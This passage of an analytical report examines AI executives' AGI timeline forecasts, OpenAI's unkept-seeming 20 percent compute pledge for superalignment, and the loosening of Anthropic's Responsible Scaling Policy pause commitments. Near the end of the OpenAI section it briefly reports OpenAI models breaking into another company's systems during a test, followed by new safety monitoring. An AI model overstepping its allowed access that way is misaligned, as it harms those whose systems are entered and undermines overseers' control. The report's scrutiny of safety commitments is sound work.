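| Musk | July 2026 | AI may surpass human intelligence | By July 2031 | "May" |
| Musk | August 31, 2026 | "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level" | End of 2027 | Digital work only; no hedge |
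| Musk | September 2026 | AI will beat people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | All fields |
| Musk | October 2026 | AI will surpass most people's abilities | — | Most people |

### Which dates and definitions moved

Musk has twice given a later date for human-level AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent skeptic about AI forecasts, compared Musk's forecasts of April 2024 and August 2026 in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) and concluded that Musk had quietly replaced 2025 with 2027. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars each time and got no reply. Musk's predicted date was 20 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026, so it stayed roughly a year and a half away while more than two years went by. Musk did not acknowledge the miss in either forecast or in his statements between them. Marcus does not mention that the newer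 forecast leaves out physical work.

Musk's remaining statements from 2026 are hard to reconcile. In July, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported the longest of his time frames. In September, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported one of the shortest, the end of 2027. *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (Коммерсантъ, 2026) reported a weaker claim than either, since surpassing most people is much easier than surpassing everyone. At least one of Musk's statements will fit almost any arrival date from 2027 to 2031.

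Altman's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. His 2025 forecast for the presidential term implies a date about a year or two earlier than the one he gave a German newspaper that September. Fortune (2025) called the September forecast his boldest prediction yet. The following June, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented the same sentence, by then nine months old, in almost the same words, so a reader could easily have taken it for a new forecast. According to Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, a weak secondary source, he told Forbes in March that OpenAI had basically built AGI. Microsoft's chief executive publicly disagreed, and Altman then explained that he hadn't meant it literally.

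Sam Altman told a podcast in July that the world was already in the singularity, saying "this is the moment" (Fortune, 2026). In a December interview, he said that the singularity was near, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). These statements conflict unless the term is defined very loosely, and Sanders notes that it has no agreed threshold. Altman also said in the December interview that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

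By OpenAI's own account, one of its dated forecasts came true. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had aimed for an "Automated AI Research Intern" by September 2026. In August, Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reported that he considered the unreleased Astra model to be that intern. Altman announced on September 29 that OpenAI had reached the goal (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). OpenAI both set the target and judged the result, but it gave a specific month, which most entries in the table lack.

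The more ambitious date in the table comes from a TIME interview that month, Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026). According to Latent Space, Altman estimated in the interview that OpenAI would declare AGI internally by December. Latent Space normally avoids such forecasts as "ill defined and unaccountable", and this one illustrates the problem because OpenAI both sets the standard for AGI and decides when it has met it.

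OpenAI's leaders have described AGI in progressively less demanding terms. In 2023 the company wrote that AGI would elevate humanity. By the end of 2024 Altman expected it to matter less than people thought, a change noted in Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. In September 2026 Rakt (2026), in *L’intelligence de ChatGPT franchit un seuil historique*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally thought the company's new GPT-6 Astra was AGI. A week earlier, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, had told investors that AGI had already arrived "for many tasks", a looser standard than general intelligence.

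Hassabis became more specific in February 2026, when he proposed the "Einstein test" described in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026). Developers would train a model only on scientific knowledge from before 1901 and see whether it could work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Nobody could pass this test by redefining a word. It fits what Hassabis said in 2025, when he already used relativity as his example.

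Much of the shortening in Hassabis's forecasts is just time passing. 程 describes a steady acceleration, from five to ten years, to three to five in early 2026, to two to three in October, but Taylor's collection shows that he had already said three to five years in 2025. That forecast pointed to 2028 to 2030, and the October 2026 forecast falls within the same range, at late 2028 to late 2029. He did bring the date forward between June and October, when the middle of his range moved from about mid-2030 to spring 2029, and he said so openly.

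Amodei's forecast has hardly changed. In 2025 he expected AI better than almost all humans within two or three years, and his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei 2026), gives nearly the same date range. Anthropic's forecast was earlier than either of his. If the June essay now represents Anthropic's view, the company's expected date has moved later by between a few months and a year and a half. Neither he nor Anthropic had a missed date to acknowledge, since the company's forecast period doesn't end until early 2027.

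### What had come true by December 2026

Anthropic's 2025 forecast is the easiest to check because the company defined what it was predicting. It described powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world.

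In mathematics, AI has reached the first of these standards. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter *Understanding AI* called the hypothesis "math's most famous problem". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the work is also some evidence of stamina, though Alpöge guided the approach for part of it.

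The phrase "most disciplines" is harder to defend. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

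The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) is the closest thing to a test of digital work in general. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic announced 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and put GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. The projects aren't a representative sample of the economy, and Astra's score comes from a competitor, but a score so far below half makes it hard to call Astra AGI by OpenAI's own definition, which requires beating people at most valuable work.

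On the physical world, Marcus quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says no deployed humanoid robot is anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person. Anthropic's wording requires less than a productive humanoid robot, since a model that sends instructions to laboratory equipment arguably interfaces with the physical world.

Anthropic could still argue by spring that its forecast came true, because "emerge" might cover a model that the company never releases and outsiders can't test. On the public evidence, the forecast has come true for mathematics and probably for long software tasks, but it is less than half true for ordinary digital work.

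Musk's "for sure" forecast will almost certainly fail on December 31, since a system smarter than any human at anything would not lose to freelancers on most projects. His forecast for the end of 2027 is more plausible than Marcus allows. The odds of success on the index (successes divided by failures) rose from about 0.026 to 0.70 in roughly a year, a factor of 27. Another such rise at the same pace would bring them to 19, a 95 percent success rate, in late 2027. This extrapolation rests on only two data points, the remaining projects may be the hardest, and matching a freelancer would still be less than being superhuman at everything digital, but the result is close to Musk's date.

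Some companies underestimated how fast AI would progress. Taylor recorded a 2025 statement in which OpenAI said it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The Riemann proof came about two years before 2028. Hassabis also set a standard in 2025 that the proof doesn't meet. He wanted AI to invent conjectures as well as prove them, and to "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis".

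### Forecasters with nothing to sell

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions resolved by 2025.

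Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
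| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individually neither beat two crude formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. The institute also found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so the experts' better results on AI benchmark questions don't show that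 their longer forecasts are better. The superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 percent, both of which will look very low if Hassabis is right.

Experts still underestimated progress on at least one AI benchmark after 2022. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the November and December 2025 round, the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that other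 models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

The panel's median expert also gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize. The experts thought this more likely than not, and it happened, so the forecast wasn't wrong. But if they had spread their 60 percent evenly over the roughly fifteen years to 2040, each year would have had about a 4 percent chance, and they probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones.

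### Why collected forecasts look too fast

Taylor seems to have found the opposite. She graded twelve forecasts that people had made about AI in 2025, and nine had overestimated it. Her own had underestimated it, a cautious one by Marcus was correct, and another was partly right.

She warned that collections of notable forecasts about the next year are subject to a selection effect. People who expect little to happen seldom announce it, so most of the forecasts come from people who expect an impressive year.

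A second filter is that forecasts of earlier dates can be checked sooner. Suppose an event will happen in 2028 and 100 people guess the year, with 20 choosing each year from 2026 to 2030. Their average guess is exactly right. But someone checking at the end of 2026 can grade only the 20 guesses of 2026, all of which were too early. The 20 people who guessed 2030 are also off by two years, but nobody can know that until 2028.

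The tournament avoided both problems because its organizers put fixed questions to everyone. The institute also asked mainly about scores on particular tests, while many of the failed forecasts in Taylor's collection were about AGI or mass replacement of workers. Both findings can be correct, because test scores have risen faster than the experts expected and broad replacement has come more slowly than the enthusiasts expected.

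One failed forecast in her collection, made by an enthusiast, gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2025. The expert panel gave the same probability for 2040. A different company's model solved one in November 2026, eleven months after the enthusiast's deadline and thirteen years before the experts'. The enthusiast still gets a worse log score, because scoring a yes-or-no deadline doesn't measure how narrowly a forecast missed it.

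### Do executives shorten timelines to raise money?

AI companies need enormous sums, and investors will pay more for a company they believe is close to AGI. Futurism observed that Altman's claims in early 2025 suited OpenAI's need for more money and computing power. Marcus wrote that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his stock price. 新智元 argued in August 2026 that Altman had to produce AGI before OpenAI's expected listing in 2027, because a more valuable rival would have listed first.

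If this explanation is right, executives should be more optimistic in public than in private. They should forecast earlier dates as a sale of shares approaches, and nearly all their wrong forecasts should be too early. The companies that depend most on outside investors should also forecast the earliest dates.

If executives' forecasts instead reflect honest belief based on inside knowledge, their dates should move after research results, since they see unreleased models, and not depend on their companies' finances. They should also do better than outsiders on near-term questions and sometimes say things that hurt their own fundraising. Early errors don't help distinguish the two explanations, though, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or run an AI company, which is Taylor's selection effect applied to careers.

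Hassabis once fitted the fundraising explanation well, because Google can pay for his laboratory out of its other business and his dates were for years later than his rivals'. But by October 2026, his range started only a few months after Amodei's ended. He does have some money at stake, because he also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that raised $2.1 billion in May. However, he moved his date earlier most sharply after that round closed, and The Paper (澎湃新闻) gives the drug company's progress as one of his reasons.

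As Anthropic approached its share offering, its CEO, Dario Amodei, gave a later date for human-level AI than the company had published in 2025. A month before the company filed for the offering, he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, that the industry needed to slow down. He also admitted that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, and the network used that admission as the title of a clip from the interview.

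Altman's statements became more cautious in the second half of 2026, when 新智元 had expected them to become bolder. He told CNBC in September that he had no timeline for a listing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he and Brockman called in late November for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become. In December Altman said his confidence in letting AI improve itself without mishap was "not super-high". These cautious statements could also serve fundraising, since a warning about a product's power also advertises it, and shared limits would hold back OpenAI's rivals too. But this makes the fundraising explanation harder to test, because it would account equally well for bold statements and cautious ones.

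The timing of a forecast is weak evidence, because these companies are almost always raising money. According to a post that Marcus reproduces, OpenAI has agreed to buy $750 billion of computing power through 2030. With commitments that large, any forecast Altman makes will fall close to some financing.

Several people in Taylor's collection who weren't running a leading AI company gave dates close to the executives'. Andrew Critch gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, chose 2031 as his median, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who described himself as less bullish than the companies, expected it in five to ten years. The executives' dates are therefore perhaps two to five years earlier than those of many independent forecasters who follow the field closely. Fundraising could explain at most a gap of roughly that size, and selection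 probably accounts for part of it. Where independent experts' forecasts have been tested on AI benchmarks, they have predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

Musk's statements are the best fit for the fundraising explanation, because he keeps postponing the predicted date, remains certain after each miss, and doesn't acknowledge the misses. But ordinary overoptimism explains them just as well, and Marcus notes that Musk made similar errors about driverless cars for a decade. Musk's silence on the bet proves little, since a million dollars means almost nothing to him and he may never have seen the offer.

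Private forecasts made before the public ones would be much better evidence of whether executives believed what they said than any further interviews. If a chief executive publicly predicted human-level AI in 2027 while the company's hiring plans and board papers assumed 2032, the public forecast was insincere. If the internal papers also assumed 2027, the executive believed the forecast, though it may be wrong.

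## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to safety research. This differs from a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, which can be sincere and still wrong because nobody controls the date. OpenAI does control how it divides its computers among its researchers.

The company was setting up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to align systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher and run it on "vast amounts of compute" (computing power).

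### What the wording left open

OpenAI made the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). At the top, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it pledged the same share to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", this time adding the words "over the next four years".

The promise covers only the computing power that OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, which may or may not include machines it had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI didn't say how much was due in each of the four years, which end in July 2027. The first version seems to give the computing power to the new team, while the second gives it to a research problem, to which OpenAI said it expected "many teams to contribute". OpenAI named nobody to check whether it kept the promise. It also didn't say how much computing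 power it had, so outsiders couldn't work out what a fifth of it was.

Many people understood the pledge to be simpler and larger than it was. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it includes later purchases. Leike also used shorthand when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

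### How small a fifth can become

As an illustration, suppose the machines OpenAI had in July 2023 could do 100 units of computing a year, and its total computing power then tripled every year. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI promised alignment research 20 units in total over four years, or 5 a year. On a more generous reading, it promised a fifth of the 2023 machines for all four years, or 20 units a year. Someone who heard "20% of OpenAI's compute" would expect a fifth of the growing total.

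| Year | OpenAI's total | 5 units a year | 20 units a year | A fifth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% of total | 20% of total | 20 units |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 60 units |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 180 units |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 540 units |
| All four | 4,000 | 0.5% (20 units) | 2% (80 units) | 800 units |

The listener expects 40 times as much as the narrowest reading requires, and both can point to the same sentence.

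The promise is weaker still because it had no schedule. If OpenAI gave 1 unit in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth, it would keep its word on the narrowest reading. Those 17 units would be only 0.6 percent of the fourth year's computing, whereas giving all 20 in the first year would have taken a fifth of that year's. The longer OpenAI waited, the smaller the share of its computing it would have to give up, but the researchers would get most of their computing power just before the deadline for solving the problem.

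According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever explained to OpenAI's team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

### What the team received

Kahn's article, published in Fortune on May 21, 2024, relied on about six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team had never received close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set the team's computing budget every quarter, as it did for other teams, and researchers who needed more between budget meetings had to request "flex" time on the company's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The sources said executives routinely rejected these requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology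 officer, took part in some of the decisions. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned that May, in the same week as Sutskever. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his posts on X, where he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members, less than eleven months into a four-year plan.

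A New Yorker investigation gave a more exact figure in April 2026. According to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

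The four people may overlap with Kahn's six, so there may be fewer than ten independent witnesses. All but Leike spoke anonymously, and some may have resented losing their team. But Leike complained about computing power under his own name. OpenAI did not comment to Fortune and has published no usage records that contradict him.

The reported figure is far below what most listeners expected. Whether it also falls short of the narrowest reading depends on how much computing power OpenAI had in the first year, when an even schedule required 5 units. If the total was still about 100 units, the team got only 1 or 2. If rapid expansion had raised the average for the year to 250 units, 2 percent would be exactly 5. The old chips are also compatible with the wording, since the promise was about the computing power of July 2023, and that hardware gets older every year.

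### Why the computing power didn't arrive

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and several other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Sam Altman, and staff forced his return. Sutskever then stopped working at the company, which left the team without the one person who had enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts suggest that the team's share depended on internal bargaining, which a promise of a fixed amount should have made unnecessary.

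According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Her reported remark is strange if the promise is read in the narrowest way, because giving up 5 percent of the computing power in the first year, and much less later, would have been inconvenient but hardly unrealistic. She may have understood the promise as generously as the public did, or OpenAI may have been unwilling to spare even 5 percent. The remark doesn't establish when the executives decided the commitment was unrealistic. The promise was insincere if they already thought so in July 2023, and careless if they only did the calculations afterwards.

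OpenAI benefited from the promise right away, since the announcement was also a job advertisement for machine learning researchers. Leike told the New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". Mowshowitz is especially angry because OpenAI volunteered the promise, people acted on it, and an executive then dismissed it as unrealistic.

The New Yorker estimated that the pledged computing power was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Spending that much on alignment would have been credible evidence of OpenAI's commitment, but announcing the plan cost almost nothing, and the people best placed to notice a broken promise had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn writes that departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI cancel their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, but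 former employees deciding whether to talk couldn't count on it going unenforced.

OpenAI might have moved computing power elsewhere for a respectable reason. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. They may have been right about which safety research does the most good. But that would have been a reason to revise the promise openly, and OpenAI next said it was still keeping the promise.

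### The reply to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five senators wrote to Altman, asking first whether OpenAI still planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They cited the original announcement but paraphrased it loosely. Leaving out the 2023 limit made the promise larger, while replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety made it easier to keep.

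Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. He wrote that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety, and that this was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not to one team. He said OpenAI continued to uphold the commitment but gave no figure for the computing power it had used. Altman posted a shorter version on X the next day, which NDTV reproduced.

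| Date | Statement | Computing power | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 5, 2023 | OpenAI's announcement | 20% of what it had "secured to date" | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| July 22, 2024 | Senators' question | 20% of "its computing resources" | Not given | AI safety research |
| July 31, 2024 | Kwon's reply | At least 20% of what it "had secured" | Several years | Safety across the company |
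| August 1, 2024 | Altman's post | "at least 20% of the computing resources" | Not given | Safety across the company |

Altman introduced his version with "as we said last july", but he left out Kwon's words "had secured", so most readers would take it to mean a fifth of all of OpenAI's computing power. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported Kwon's letter the same way, as a promise of 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources.

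Kwon was right that the promise was never made to the Superalignment team alone. In the announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected others to contribute, from developing new methods to deploying them. The claim that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to that one team relies on the announcement's opening lines and overlooks the later paragraph.

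The original announcement doesn't support the rest of his reading. It committed the 20 percent to superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI presented as an unsolved problem that its existing techniques couldn't handle. Near the end, it described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, disinformation, bias and other harms. That sentence is about the team and not the computing power, so it doesn't explicitly rule out counting those efforts toward the 20 percent. The case for counting them is weak, though, because the announcement treats them as separate work that OpenAI was already doing.

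The promise is much easier to keep if existing product work counts toward it. If OpenAI was already using 6 units a year to test and adjust its products before the announcement, the same work would come to 24 units over four years. On Kwon's reading, OpenAI could then have kept a promise of 20 units without giving researchers any more computing time. OpenAI left the 2023 text in place but reinterpreted what would satisfy it.

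Kwon's "always" is a claim about what OpenAI intended in 2023, which internal documents could confirm or refute. The public evidence counts against it. If the company had always meant safety work in general, Murati could easily have answered Leike's complaint by saying that other teams were using the computing power. Instead, she reportedly told him the commitment was unrealistic. OpenAI could also have given Fortune this explanation in May, ten weeks before Kwon wrote his letter.

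### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the promised 20 percent it has used, or for what. It has released one other figure about computing power and safety, which is easy to confuse with the pledge because it is also 20 percent. In August 2026, after its models broke into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, including a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), the system adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. If that work used 10 of every 100 units of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 2 more. Monitoring is also an ongoing operation, not research into aligning smarter systems, so it wouldn't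 count toward the promise as OpenAI wrote it, though it might count under "safety efforts across the entire company".

The summary of Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, likewise describes OpenAI shifting resources toward safety that month but gives no amount. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that confidence in safety should increasingly set the pace of AI progress. He called for independent verification of safety at the leading laboratories but didn't mention any share of computing power.

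OpenAI may now be devoting far more computing power to alignment than it promised in 2023. If its computing power has grown nearly as fast as in the example, the narrowest version of the promise would be trivial to keep before it expires next July. Outsiders would learn little from OpenAI keeping it, because a company that didn't care about alignment could do the same.

### A version outsiders could check

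OpenAI could have made a promise of the same size that left much less room for argument. For example:

> Until July 4, 2027, our researchers may draw on a reserve of 20 units of computing power for work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. One unit is 1 percent of what the machines we were running on July 5, 2023 can do in a year. Five units become available each year, and unused units carry over. While units remain, we will not refuse a request for qualifying research. Testing, training and monitoring our products do not qualify. An independent auditor holds a record of the size of a unit and can read our allocation logs. Each July the auditor will publish how much researchers requested, received and used, and what share of our total computing power this was. We will announce any change to this promise 90 days in advance.

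A reserve works better than a spending target because 25 people might not have been able to use 5 units well in their first year, and a target would encourage them to waste some. A reserve also lets an auditor count refused requests, the central complaint in Kahn's article. If the unit measures the work the machines can do, an hour on the oldest chips counts for less than an hour on the newest. If OpenAI tells only the auditor the size of a unit, it can keep its total from competitors but can't choose a smaller base later.

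An auditor would find it hardest to check which research counts as safety research. Methods for supervising a very capable model also improve products, and a company short of alignment projects could relabel ordinary projects as alignment work. The auditor would have to read a sample of the projects and would sometimes disagree with OpenAI about which ones qualify.

Finding an auditor looks easier than it did in 2023. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees and rules for publishing results. The announced subjects don't include computing budgets, but logs of how computing power is allocated are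 probably less sensitive than the unreleased models.

Publishing the share every year would have mattered most to the public. With computing power tripling every year, the auditor would have reported 5 percent the first time and 0.2 percent the last, if researchers used each year's allotment. A company that expected those figures to be published would have had a reason to announce "about half a percent of our computing power over the next four years" from the start, or to promise much more.

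## Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic publicly rewrote its best-known safety promise and kept a log of every version, whereas OpenAI kept the wording of its computing pledge but changed what counted toward it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had promised to pause if a model was about to become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and the company didn't have them. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI accelerating AI research.

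### The pause and its exceptions

Version 1.0 of the policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It matched levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter one for more capable models, such as those that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organization GovAI, says the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

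The first version had one narrow exception, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a malicious developer was advancing so fast and carelessly that a global catastrophe was close, and AI could help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have fit that description.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, greatly broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. The company said it would then also press the US government to regulate. The exception now required only a rival that was about as advanced and less careful, rather than a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Such rivals are common in a close race, so the exception could have covered most of the cases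 in which a pause would have been expensive.

Anthropic put this exception in a footnote. In its summary of the same version, it said it was maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

With version 2.0, the company also admitted some lapses from the policy's first year. In its running log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and extended the testing interval to six months. An outsider would probably never have discovered the three-day delay, so the admission counts in the company's favor, although the company loosened the rule at the same time.

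Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. On May 14, it decided that ASL-3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. It explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that few employees would be capable of theft. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic loosened the standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet it.

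### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. For more advanced models, it divided its safeguards into those it planned to adopt whatever its rivals did and those it recommended for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, which had been part of Anthropic's own plan for higher safety levels.

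In exchange, the company promised to disclose more. Every three to six months, it would publish a Risk Report with its overall judgment of how dangerous its models were and its reasons for continuing anyway. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it called public targets and "not hard commitments".

An appendix to version 3.0 contains two promises to delay, though people often say that version dropped the pause altogether. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good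 as theirs.

Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because the first requires Anthropic to have a larger lead and the second requires that no competitor be careless. Anthropic describes the industry in roughly these terms when it explains why it can't pause alone, so the promises apply mainly in circumstances the company doesn't expect.

Version 3.0 also changed the thresholds for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than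 it would like. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had voluntarily produced a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material as an affirmative case would have.

### The edits since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The table lists the changes in each version that are most relevant to a pause or to who would decide whether one was necessary.

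| Version | Date | Change | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency | Starting point |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Exception extends to any rival near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Looser |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
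| 3.0 | February 2026 | General pause removed; Risk Reports, Roadmap and two promises to delay added | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Research threshold clarified; company notes it may still choose to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside review and must approve reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
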